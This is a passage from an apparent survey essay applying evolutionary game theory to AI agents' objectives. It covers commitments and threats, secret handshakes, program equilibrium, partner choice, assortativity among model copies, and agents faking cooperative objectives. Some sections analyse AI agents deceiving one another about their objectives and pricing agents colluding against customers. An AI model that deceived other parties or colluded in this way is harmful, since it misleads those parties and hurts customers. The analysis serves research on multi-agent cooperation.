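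DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but reply that an agent has to develop the ability to optimise only once, whereas it has to learn a separate rule for every new situation and recognise when to use it. They also note that their procedure fits agents that learn during their lifetimes better than genetic inheritance, because the simulated agents calculated the best reply to an opponent rather than copying whichever agent had earned the most.

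The paper suggests that the argument may carry over to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise complex policies and neural networks seem to favour simple functions. What counts as a parameter is less clear for an agent built on a language model. "Try to beat the competition" is a shorter instruction than a separate quantity for each of a hundred markets, but a large model may be able to store a hundred quantities using very little of its capacity. If so, the simulations give little reason to expect the agent to prefer a general objective.

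### Threats that agents rarely carry out

A commitment to punish fixes a response rather than an action. Schelling distinguished threats that merely inform the other side of what one would do anyway from threats that one would not want to carry out, before or after the event. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents wants management to believe the threat, but doesn't want to strike. Schelling thought a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage, and that truly vengeful people can do this most easily.

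Explaining how vengefulness gets started is harder. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem. A slightly vengeful agent loses fitness by retaliating but does so too weakly to deter anyone, so selection works against vengefulness until it is strong enough to change what others do. They argue that interactions in small groups can overcome the problem.

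*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models large groups whose members sometimes make mistakes and see each other's vengefulness imperfectly. The model has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, only agents without a taste for vengeance survive, and nobody gains from cooperating. In the other, both types survive and share the gains from cooperation. Vengefulness can therefore be good for a population, and a developer who removed it from every agent might also remove the cooperation it supports.

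Selection does little to keep threats proportionate, even when the threats are useful. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per meeting from an arrangement that either could break, and a visible threat of punishment deters both from breaking it. The only breaches are accidental, once in 10,000 meetings. A punishment that loses the punisher 1 lowers its average earnings by 0.0001 per meeting, and a harsher one that loses it 10 lowers them by 0.001. The harsher agent therefore earns 0.0009 less per meeting, or 0.03% of its earnings, which chance could easily hide in a small population. If harsher punishment doesn't reduce the punisher's earnings any further, this selection pressure against it disappears, however much the other agent suffers.

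Schelling similarly argued that a deterrent threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out, so its size matters only if it makes the threat hard to believe. For example, people may not believe a threat to punish a minor offence with atomic destruction. Visible objectives would remove this limit, because others could see that the agent would carry out its threat.

In the earlier extreme example of agents that would punish a single betrayal forever, harsh and mild punishers earn exactly the same. Macé and colleagues add that a plain desire to hurt wrongdoers may be simpler for a network to learn than calculating which punishment would deter. Human behaviour offers some support for this. A 2019 review of revenge research, which they cite, found that people choose punishments to fit the offence more than to deter, and that in experiments they take revenge even on partners they know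 they won't meet again.

However, complexity may also make punishment harder to sustain. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss an older result that "moralistic" strategies, which punish wrongdoers and anyone who fails to punish them, can keep almost any behaviour stable. An agent using such a strategy must recognise what counts as an offence and as a punishment in each game. If obeying the norm is only slightly better than being punished, an agent can do better by using a simpler strategy and accepting the punishment. Pressure towards simplicity may therefore remove elaborate systems of punishment while leaving a simple preference for revenge.

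### Incompatible commitments

Commitment gives an agent an advantage as long as the other side is still free to give way. Schelling imagines a culture where everyone accepts "cross my heart" as binding, so the first to make an offer wins. But if the parties negotiate by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible offers, and the sale fails even though both would have preferred it.

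The same can happen to trading agents. In the earlier example, buyers copied a prompt that tells their agents to pay no more than $550 for goods worth $1,000 to the buyers. Suppose that sellers who would accept $400 have also copied a prompt, which tells their agents to refuse anything below $900. Each prompt spread because agents using it did well against flexible agents. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with these prompts meet, they make no deal, and their owners together lose $600 of possible gains. As in Chicken, selection stops favouring commitment only once such failures are common enough to cancel the gains that committed agents make from flexible ones.

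Better communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Schelling noted that a party known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing. Owners may therefore have reason to commit their agents early and stop them from receiving further information. If both owners do this, neither agent can adjust to the other's commitment.

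## Objectives that depend on who the other agent is

The committed agents in the previous section behave the same way towards everyone. An agent that can read objectives can instead hold firm against most agents and cooperate with a few. Selection can then favour cooperation even in games where it would otherwise favour defection or spite.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so a population of defectors is evolutionarily stable as long as agents treat everyone alike.

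### The secret handshake

Suppose newcomers with a recognisable signal make up a share ε of this population. They defect against defectors and cooperate with each other. A newcomer meets a defector with probability 1 − ε and earns 1, and meets another newcomer with probability ε and earns 3, so on average it earns

1(1 − ε) + 3ε = 1 + 2ε

The defectors earn 1 in every meeting, so the newcomers do better however rare they are. Their lead grows from 0.02 when they are 1% of the population to 1 when they are half of it.

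Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, introduced this kind of mutant and called its signal a secret handshake. A spiteful firm gains because its rivals give way, whereas these mutants gain only from meeting each other, so the handshake works even though the residents don't change their behaviour.

Robson's simplest example was a coordination game in which two agents earn 2 each if both use a new standard, 1 each if both use an old one, and nothing if they use different ones. A population on the old standard is stable, because an agent that switches alone earns nothing. Now suppose a small share ε of the population are newcomers who recognize each other by a signal. They use the old standard with residents and the new one with each other, so they earn 1 + ε on average while residents earn 1, and they take over. The new standard then lasts, because an agent that gives the signal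 but uses the old standard earns nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent that gives the signal and then defects earns 4. Robson concluded that a population playing the game once per meeting can cooperate temporarily but not permanently. He was more optimistic about the repeated game, where his argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable".

Costly signals make it harder for newcomers to get started. If the signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1, newcomers earn 0.9 + 2ε, which is less than the defectors earn until newcomers make up 5% of the population. Wiseman and Yilankaya studied costly signals in the repeated game in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* and found that as mutations become rarer, the population still cooperates for a positive fraction of the time.

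### Why a stable outcome must be efficient

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) extended the handshake to the evolution of objectives. In its model, agents from one large population meet at random and play a symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions. Mutants can have any objective that ranks the outcomes of the game. If agents see each other's objectives perfectly, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both agents used it.

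The proof relies on mutants that don't care which outcome occurs. Since such a mutant is willing to take any action, in one equilibrium it copies the residents when it meets them and plays the efficient action with its own kind. The residents can see that it is different, but they care only about outcomes. Since it acts just as another resident would, they have no reason to respond differently.

The same argument applies to the two-firm market. Firms with the stable spiteful weight of −1/3 each bring 0.375 to market and earn 0.094. An indifferent mutant can bring 0.375 against these firms and 0.25 against another mutant, where each earns 0.125. When mutants make up 10% of the population, they earn 0.097 on average, while the spiteful firms still earn 0.094.

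The theorem doesn't show that selection will lead to efficiency. It requires only that an indifferent agent could cooperate with its own kind, though such an agent has no reason to. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee stability. Two firms with α = 1 produce the efficient 1/4 each, but when an egoist meets one of these altruists, the egoist produces 1/2 and earns 0.25, while the altruist produces and earns nothing. The altruist is content with this because their total profit is the same as when each firm earns 0.125.

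"Efficient" here also means efficient only for the agents playing the game. In the two-firm market, the efficient outcome is the one a monopolist would choose, which leaves customers worse off. Conitzer and Oesterheld generally want AI agents to cooperate, but they name collusion between pricing algorithms as a case where cooperation is a problem.

### The conflict with stable spite

Spite is stable in the two-firm market, while the other result is that only efficient outcomes can be stable. The two results are consistent because they allow different objectives to arise, though both assume full visibility, random meetings and selection on earnings in the base game. Bester and Güth's model and its extensions allow only a weight on the other's payoff, and no such weight makes a firm indifferent to everything. With only these objectives available, no mutant can both copy spiteful firms when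 it meets them and cooperate with its own kind. Heifetz and colleagues consider many kinds of distortion, but they too study one family at a time.

In Dekel and colleagues' model, agents care only about outcomes, not about whom they are playing. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, removed this restriction and kept almost everything else in the model. They found that any symmetric outcome can then be stable if it gives agents more than their *minmax* payoff, which is the highest payoff an agent can secure when the other agent tries to keep that payoff as low as possible.

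In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, because an agent whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect too. Suppose residents cooperate with each other half the time and always defect against anyone else. They earn 2 from each other, while a mutant can earn at most 1 from them. If mutants make up a share ε of the population and cooperate among themselves, they average 1 + 2ε, while residents average at least 2 − ε, so residents do better as long as ε is less than a third. The handshake no longer works, because residents defect against anyone who is different, even someone who acts exactly as they do.

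The table below applies these results to the two-firm market. The last row uses the fact that a resident can leave a stranger with no profit by bringing 1.

| Objectives that can arise | Quantity each firm can bring in a stable population | Earnings each |
|---|---|---|
| Any weight on the rival's payoff | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Any objective about the outcome | No quantity except 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Any objective, including ones that depend on the rival's type | Any quantity between 0 and 0.5 | Anything above 0, up to 0.125 |

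Objectives that depend on the other agent's type are plausible. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment in which workers' wages combined an amount chosen by the firm with a random amount. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether the firm had chosen a low amount and luck had raised it, or a high amount and luck had lowered it. In an earlier model by the economist David Levine, which fits behaviour in several experiments, people are more altruistic towards those who are themselves altruistic.

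Herold and Kuzmics found that when objectives can depend on the other agent's type, agents that treat all types alike are usually unstable or only weakly stable, while some discriminating types are stable in every game. Their theory therefore predicts that agents will discriminate, but not how well they will treat each other. A population of AI agents could become stuck in a bad outcome because each agent punishes any newcomer that might improve the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, residents only need to recognise that a newcomer isn't one of them and don't have to read its exact objective.

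### The cost of recognising one's own kind

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a higher complexity cost keeps handshakers out. A handshaker has to choose between equilibria depending on whom it meets, which they claim is more complex than either playing a fixed action or optimising with a single weight. Among residents that always play the ordinary equilibrium action, a rare handshaker can at best match their payoff before complexity costs, so its higher cost makes it die out.

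The argument holds only if handshakers are rare enough. In the two-firm market, residents that always bring 1/3 earn 0.111, and two handshakers can earn 0.125 each. If the handshake costs 0.0001, handshakers earn more on average than residents once they exceed about 0.7% of the population. A single mutant would fail, but a developer that released many copies of a handshaker at once might start above that threshold.

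DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume a penalty on recognition without measuring it, and their proof covers only a single game in which residents play a fixed action. Their case for lasting altruism and spite depends on agents that play several games, for which they only conjecture that a large enough penalty would keep handshakers out. Recognition may also take software little computation, since a program that can read its opponent's code needs only one comparison to check whether the opponent is an exact copy.

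### Programs that read each other's code

Source code shows everything a program will do in a given situation, apart from the results of any random draws. Game theorists study this extreme form of visibility with *program games*. As in the open-source games mentioned earlier, players submit programs that can read each other's code.

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2, but each values a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to their own towns, each fund gets 30,000 by its own measure. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one gives to global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If AI systems with public code manage the funds, each can make its donation depend on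 what the other's code will do.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a simple solution, which others had anticipated as early as the 1980s. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once, so nobody can retaliate later.

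This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly. Two programs that follow the same rule but name a variable differently will defect against each other. The funds' programs would probably differ in more important ways, since each may contain code for its own causes.

A program could look at the opponent's behaviour instead, by running the opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the following happens:

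1. The program makes a random draw. With a probability of 1% it cooperates immediately, without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code and gives that code its own code as the opponent.
3. The simulated opponent makes its own random draw. It either cooperates immediately or starts a simulation of the first program, which makes another draw.
4. Sooner or later one of these simulations cooperates without looking further. The simulation above it copies that action, the next one up copies it too, and so on until the original program cooperates.

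Each draw has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 100 draws on average. The probability that it is still running after 1,000 draws is about 0.004%, and the probability that it never ends is zero. The chain can only end with cooperation, so two such programs always cooperate.

It also doesn't pay to submit a different program. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q against this program. The simulated opponent receives the same information as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. Using the payoffs above, the opponent earns

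1.03 + 1.97q

The opponent's average payoff is highest at q = 1, where it always cooperates and earns 3. A program that always defects earns 1.03, which is 0.03 more than it would get from mutual defection, because Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating its opponent in 1% of games. Lowering that probability would reduce the defector's gain but make the simulations longer. Raising it to 10% would mean two copies of the program needed only ten draws on average, but a defector would earn 1.3.

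Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy that begins a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each simulation plays the role of an earlier round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. Other researchers use programs that don't simulate the opponent and cooperate only if they can prove from the code that the opponent will also cooperate.

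### Which programs would spread

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in equilibrium, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) proves that when players observe each other's strategies with certainty, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. Showing that two programs are in equilibrium therefore doesn't explain how the players came to submit them.

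Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that program equilibrium assumes rational designers and leaves open how the agents should learn or reason. Selection requires neither rational designers nor agents that learn or reason. If successful programs are copied into a population of defectors, the outcome depends on how much each kind of program earns while it is still rare.

The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is a secret handshaker whose signal is its entire code. It earns 1 + 2ε among defectors and starts to spread as soon as two copies can meet. Once it is common, any other program earns at most 1 against it, even an improved version of itself. If a developer fixes a bug in a few copies, the corrected copies and the old ones defect against each other. The corrected copies earn little more than 1, the old ones earn nearly 3, and selection removes the corrected copies.

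If ten versions of the program start with equal shares, each earns only 1.2, because nine out of ten meetings are with a different version. A version that gains a larger share by chance then earns more and grows faster. Which version wins may therefore depend little on its quality.

Oesterheld's program has more trouble spreading at first because it sometimes cooperates with defectors. It earns 0.99 against a defector, while defectors earn 1 against each other, so it earns more than they do overall only once it makes up more than about 0.5% of the population. Once it is established, different versions of it can cooperate with each other, so developers can update their agents without losing their partners' cooperation.

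But the tolerance of Oesterheld's program can indirectly help defectors. A program that always cooperates earns 3 against Oesterheld's program, which also earns 3 against itself, so selection doesn't remove unconditional cooperators. If chance raised their share above about two thirds, defectors could earn more than 3 and begin to spread. The program that checks for exact copies doesn't have this weakness, because it defects against unconditional cooperators too.

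### Choosing partners by their objectives

So far, we have assumed that agents meet at random, so a rare cooperator nearly always meets defectors. If agents can choose their partners, cooperators can find each other. Handshakers that make up 1% of the population earn an average of 1.02 in the Prisoner's Dilemma when meetings are random, but 3 if they can always pair up with each other.

Wang and Wu model this choice by requiring that no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners. Partners can also assign roles at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide who gets the better one. Selection then depends on each type's average earnings in the resulting pairings.

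Egoists can do badly in this model because they cannot cooperate in equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that maximise the pair's total earnings (α = 1) can also do badly. In the two-firm market, such an agent is as satisfied with an egoist that takes the whole profit of 0.25 as with a partner that takes half. It has no reason to leave, so egoists can keep exploiting it.

Wang and Wu report that every fixed mixture of the two motives, for any weight α between 0 and 1, does worse than another type in at least one game. But two other types of objective earn at least as much as any competitor in every game the model covers, whatever share of the population each makes up.

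An agent with the objective Wang and Wu call *morally constrained selfish* values its own earnings, but only when the pair achieves the highest possible total. It values every other outcome at zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it values mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting against a cooperator at zero, even though defecting would earn it 4. Two such agents can always achieve the highest total, and they can toss a coin for the roles when these pay unequally, so each averages half. An agent of this type that expects less than half from its current partner can therefore leave and pair up with another in the same position. No other type can average more than half, because no pair can earn more than the highest total.

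The other successful type, *parochial efficient*, values only interactions with its own type, and in those it maximises the pair's total. These agents pair up with each other. If one of them accepts a worse role, the benefit goes to another agent with the same objective, so the type as a whole loses nothing. According to Wang and Wu, this type keeps its advantage even when agents can't see each other's objectives directly, while the morally constrained type can lose it.

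Spite does badly when agents choose their partners, because a reputation for spite helps an agent only if others have to deal with it. Wang and Wu show that selection works against any type whose members, when paired with each other, prefer an inefficient equilibrium to all others. In the two-firm market, two firms with a weight of −1/3 have only one equilibrium, which earns them 0.094 each, while two parochial efficient firms earn 0.125 each.

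The model assumes that agents can find better partners without cost or delay. If looking for a partner takes time, an agent may accept a worse one, and rare types will have the most trouble finding each other. Even when partner choice works well, it may not preserve the objective a developer specified. An owner who wants good deals may end up with an agent that places no value on profitable deals with outsiders.

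### Agents from different developers

In most of these models, all agents belong to one population, so an agent of a new type can meet others of its type. But a buyer's agent may deal only with sellers' agents, and one developer's agents may deal mainly with another's. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) models this situation with separate populations that evolve side by side. Each game has one player from each population, so agents from the same population never meet.

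Suppose the agents of two developers play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and all of them defect. If only one developer introduces handshakers, they never meet an agent that returns the signal, and they earn 1 like everyone else. If handshakers make up a share ε of each developer's agents, each handshaker earns 1 + 2ε. Handshakers therefore gain an advantage only if both developers introduce them and each developer's handshakers recognise the other's.

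Tu and Juang found that when objectives are fully visible, a stable outcome must be *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no alternative would make one side better off without making another worse off. This condition often doesn't determine how the gains are divided. For the earlier buyer and seller, with limits of $1,000 and $400, sales at $450 and $950 are both Pareto-efficient. When visibility is almost perfect, a weaker condition applies to outcomes in which no one randomises. Such outcomes can't be stable if some alternative would make every side better off, but they may be stable even if an alternative would help only some sides and hurt none.

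Tu and Juang also show that, with two populations, a Pareto-efficient outcome is stable if each side would lose by changing its action alone. With three or more populations, this condition is not enough, because some populations can gain at the expense of others. Suppose agents from three developers each earn 2, and any agent that changes its action alone earns less. Suppose also that agents from the first two developers could earn 3 each by changing their actions together, which would leave the third developer's agents with nothing. The original outcome is still Pareto-efficient, because the change would make the third developer's agents worse off. But mutants from the first two developers that recognised each other could make this change and spread.

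Tu and Juang also found three-population games in which mutants can succeed even though every joint change hurts at least one of the agents making it. This is possible because a type's gains in some meetings can make up for its losses in others. They prove that an outcome is stable if every group that changed its actions together would reduce its combined earnings. This condition is demanding, and a market with many developers may have no outcome that satisfies it.

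## Objectives that are partly visible, hidden or faked

Agents in the earlier models can usually read each other's objectives without error. Real agents may see only another agent's prompt or track record, or nothing at all. An agent that benefits from looking cooperative also has a reason to mislead them.

### When nobody can see objectives

If objectives are hidden, an unusual objective can affect an agent's fitness only through the agent's own actions. A firm with a weight of −1/3 on its rival's payoff therefore earns 0.108 among egoists who can't recognise it, as it did against firms that always bring 1/3. This is less than the 0.111 that egoists earn against each other.

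Hidden spite doesn't survive where it is already common either. An egoist that knows how firms typically behave earns 0.098 among spiteful firms, while the spiteful firms earn 0.094 against each other. If its rivals can see that it is an egoist, it earns only 0.090.

In 2001, Ok and Vega-Redondo and, separately, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when objectives are hidden, selection brings behaviour back to an equilibrium in terms of fitness. Dekel and colleagues confirmed this for games with finitely many actions. A stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and every *strict* equilibrium, in which each side would lose by changing its action alone, can be stable. Alger and Weibull note in their survey that when objectives are hidden, egoism is stable against any objective that leads to different behaviour, provided the population is very large and agents meet at random.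 In small populations, selection on relative success can still favour hidden spite.

These results describe how agents behave and only partly determine their objectives. A firm that only wants to bring a quantity of 1/3 earns as much as an egoist, so selection doesn't remove it. If costs later rose and the best quantity fell to 1/4, only the egoist would adapt. Hidden objectives can therefore change by chance for a long time without visible effect, as long as the agents keep playing the same games.

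The equilibrium can also be bad. In Robson's coordination game, agents earn 2 each on a new standard and 1 each on an old one, but both standards are stable if newcomers can't recognise each other.

The return to equilibrium has a few exceptions. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, mention two models. In one, agents hold mistaken beliefs that their experience never corrects. In the other, selection doesn't always favour the type that earns more, so several biases can persist unseen because each roughly offsets the others' errors.

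### Objectives that agents see some of the time

Dekel and colleagues also let each agent learn its opponent's objective with probability p and otherwise learn nothing. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, the results for full and zero visibility mostly hold at nearby values of p. Only efficient outcomes can be stable when p is close to 1, and only equilibria can be stable when p is close to 0. But an inefficient equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 may stop being stable as soon as p is above zero.

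The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 shows how. Among defectors, introduce agents that cooperate only when they recognise their own kind. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does. When two of these agents meet, each therefore loses 1 with probability p and gains 3 with probability p, for an average of

1 − p + 3p = 1 + 2p

They earn 1 against defectors, the same as defectors earn against each other, so they have an advantage at any p above zero, though it may be tiny. If they make up 1% of the population and recognise each other 1% of the time, they earn 0.0002 more than defectors, and chance could easily outweigh that.

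In the coordination game, the same plan works only with much better visibility. If only one of two newcomers recognises the other and switches to the new standard, both earn nothing. Each earns an average of 2p² + (1 − p)² from the other, which is more than 1 only if p is above 2/3.

Recognition must also be accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal about an opponent's objective is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive the signal. Even fairly good signals can fail when the agents looking for each other are rare. Suppose 90% of conditional cooperators carry a mark, but so do 10% of defectors. If cooperators make up 1% of the population, mistakenly cooperating with defectors lowers their average payoff by 0.099 per meeting, while successful cooperation raises it by only 0.018. They do better than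 defectors only once they exceed about 6% of the population.

In the base game, partial visibility weakens altruism and spite gradually. Suppose a rival sees a firm's objective with probability p, and the firm doesn't know whether the rival has seen it. The rival adjusts to an unusual objective only when it sees it, so its average adjustment is p times the reaction slope r. The earlier derivation then gives α = pr instead of α = r, and the stable weight becomes

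α = pκ/(2 − pκ)

| Chance of seeing the objective | Stable α, κ = −1 | Earnings each | Stable α, κ = 0.5 | Earnings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.33 | 0.094 | 0.33 | 0.469 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0.102 | 0.14 | 0.455 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.109 | 0.03 | 0.446 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.444 |

When objectives are less visible, firms in the two-firm market are better off and partners in a joint project are worse off. A policy that makes AI agents' objectives easier to read could therefore help or hurt those agents, depending on how they interact.

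### Agents that often meet their own kind

Cooperation can survive even when agents can't see each other's objectives, if they meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Economists measure this tendency with the *index of assortativity*, σ, which is the probability that a resident meets another resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, in the limit as mutants become very rare. σ is 0 when meetings are random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

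Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which hidden objective is stable for a given σ, and allowed almost any objective to compete. The answer is an agent that maximises

(1 − λ)u(x, y) + λu(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own action and y is the other agent's. The first term is what the agent actually earns, and the second is what it would earn if the other agent also chose x. Alger and Weibull compare the second term to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. They call λ the degree of morality, and its stable value is σ.

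To see why, consider a rare mutant that plays x where residents play y. It meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ)u(x, y) + σu(x, x) on average. An agent with λ = σ chooses x to maximise this amount. Once a population of such agents has settled on an action, no mutant can earn more by playing a different one.

If an agent with this objective expects its partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 4(1 − λ) + λ, or 4 − 3λ, so it cooperates if λ is at least 1/3. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 3λ and defecting at 1, which gives the same threshold. Selection therefore supports cooperation only if σ is at least 1/3. A defector among cooperators earns 3.4 at σ = 0.2 and 2.5 at σ = 0.5, while the cooperators earn 3.

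This objective differs from altruism, although both lead to cooperation here. In the coordination game, an altruist on the old standard has no reason to switch, because switching alone would leave both agents with nothing. An agent with λ above 1/2 switches anyway, because it gives enough weight to what would happen if the other agent switched too. In a two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same amount, the second term is constant. Any agent with λ below 1 then behaves like an egoist, so this kind of morality can't be detected from behavior in purely competitive games.

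Assortment can also counteract spite when objectives are visible. Alger and Weibull find that if agents see each other's objectives and differ only in α, the stable α equals σ when neither agent's action changes what the other wants to do. The stable α is higher than σ when actions are strategic complements and lower when they are strategic substitutes. In the two-firm market, their condition gives a stable α of −1/3 at σ = 0, zero at σ = 1/2 and 1 at σ = 1.

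If agents can see each other's types and adjust their own morality accordingly, selection no longer favours a single degree of morality. Alger and Lehmann, in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, find that several types can then resist every mutant. One of them is fully moral (λ = 1) towards its own type and treats others with the degree of morality that would be stable between unrelated agents.

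For humans and animals, σ is positive when two interacting individuals may have inherited their objective from the same source, such as a parent or teacher. For clones of a single parent, σ is 1.

Copies of one AI model resemble clones in this respect. If a platform supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agent, a change to the model's objective changes both agents. Suppose half of all deals happen on such platforms and the other half pair agents at random. An agent with a rare new objective then meets another with the same objective about half the time, so σ is about 1/2, well above what cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. If a developer compares candidate models by having each play only against copies of itself, σ is 1. In the two-firm market, the winner would bring 1/4, the monopoly outcome.

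However, a model's popularity doesn't automatically raise σ. If 30% of agents run on the same model and meetings are random, the other 70% meet that model just as often as its own copies do, so σ is zero. Whether two agents count as the same kind also depends on where their objectives come from. Two copies of a model have the same weights but may have different objectives if their owners wrote opposing prompts.

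### Faking a cooperative objective

A conditional cooperator relies on signs of its partner's objective. A defector that can fake those signs earns 4 from the cooperator, which earns nothing. Suppose these mimics make up a share s of the population and everyone else cooperates with anyone who shows the signs. Mimics earn 4(1 − s) + s and cooperators earn 3(1 − s), so mimics are ahead by 1 however common they become. Eventually they replace the cooperators, and the signs no longer indicate a cooperative objective.

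Suppose instead that each agent checks its partner and learns its true objective with probability p. An agent might cooperate unless the check exposes a defector. Two such agents earn 3 each, but a mimic earns 4 − 3p from them, which is more than 3 if p is below 1/3. A more suspicious agent cooperates only if the check confirms that its partner is the same kind of agent. Mimics then gain nothing, but two suspicious agents earn only 1 + 2p each. With p = 0.2, the first rule lets mimics spread, and the second keeps them out but reduces each agent's earnings to 1.4.

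The earlier models take p as given, but the ability to fake an objective, and to see through a fake, can spread in the same way as objectives do. Heller and Mohlin built a model in which these abilities and objectives evolve together. Each agent has an objective and a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees its victim's objective and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim chooses its best reply to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's objectives and play a Nash equilibrium.

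In almost all games, a population in this model can be stable only if everyone plays the efficient outcome. The proof again relies mainly on a secret handshake, this time by mutants that match the most sophisticated residents. Since everyone in a stable population takes the same action, sophistication has no benefit, and all agents have the lowest level of it.

Efficient play is stable only if agents don't gain by deceiving others. Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by the probability that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level, and call the smallest result the *effective cost of deception*. If the game has an action that holds the opponent below the efficient payoff, efficient play can be stable if and only if this cost is at least the most an agent could gain by deviating alone.

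In the Prisoner's Dilemma that gain is 4 − 3 = 1, and defection is the punishment. Suppose the second level costs 0.6 and deceives ordinary agents half the time, and higher levels offer no better ratio. The effective cost is then 1.2 and cooperation is stable, because a deceiver averages 3.5 before its cost and 2.9 after it, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the second level costs only 0.3, the deceiver gets 3.2 and cooperation breaks down. No other outcome is stable in this game either, so the population keeps changing. Collusion in the two-firm market is easier to protect from deceivers, because a firm that brings 3/8 against a rival bringing 1/4 gains only 0.016, and a small cost of deception deters it.

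Heller and Mohlin give two reasons to expect sophistication to reduce an agent's fitness. Brain tissue uses energy, and an agent that learns to deceive has less capacity left for other skills. The second reason may be weak for AI systems. If general training makes a model better at both its ordinary work and deception, the fitness lost by learning to deceive could be close to zero. The only stable outcomes would then be efficient ones from which no agent would want to deviate anyway.

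The model also assumes that equally sophisticated agents see each other's objectives perfectly. Heller and Mohlin stress that their results depend heavily on what agents observe when neither deceives the other. Two copies of an advanced AI model might be equally good at concealing their objectives. The handshake then wouldn't work between them, and mutual defection could persist.

In some games, agents with different levels of sophistication can coexist. Heller and Mohlin describe such a population for Rock-Paper-Scissors. Agents at the same level play the ordinary equilibrium against each other. More sophisticated agents beat less sophisticated ones, but their sophistication lowers their payoff by as much as these wins raise it.

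### Learning an objective from behaviour

Agents that meet repeatedly can judge each other by what they do. A mimic then has to cooperate in order to look cooperative, so it gains less from faking. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects and defects from then on, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. A partner that defects from the start earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 − 3δ per round on average. This is less than the 3 per round from steady cooperation if δ is above 1/3.

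An agent's objective can influence a partner even if the partner never tries to infer it. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners in repeated games. Each learner's strategy specified how likely it was to cooperate after each possible result of the previous round. Learners occasionally considered a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopted the new strategy if it raised the learner's own payoff. A fairness-minded learner mostly looked for strategies that narrowed the gap between the two payoffs when they were far apart, and for strategies that raised their total when they were close.

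In one game, cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. When two selfish learners started with random strategies, only about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was fairness-minded, most runs ended in cooperation. Some pairs instead started with both learners always defecting. Two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection, while pairs with one fairness-minded learner reliably did.

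Both payoffs are equal at first, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total. It begins the escape by cooperating occasionally, at a loss to itself. By making its cooperation depend on what the partner does, it can then reach a strategy against which the partner does better by cooperating. The selfish partner discovers this by trying small changes and begins to cooperate for its own benefit.

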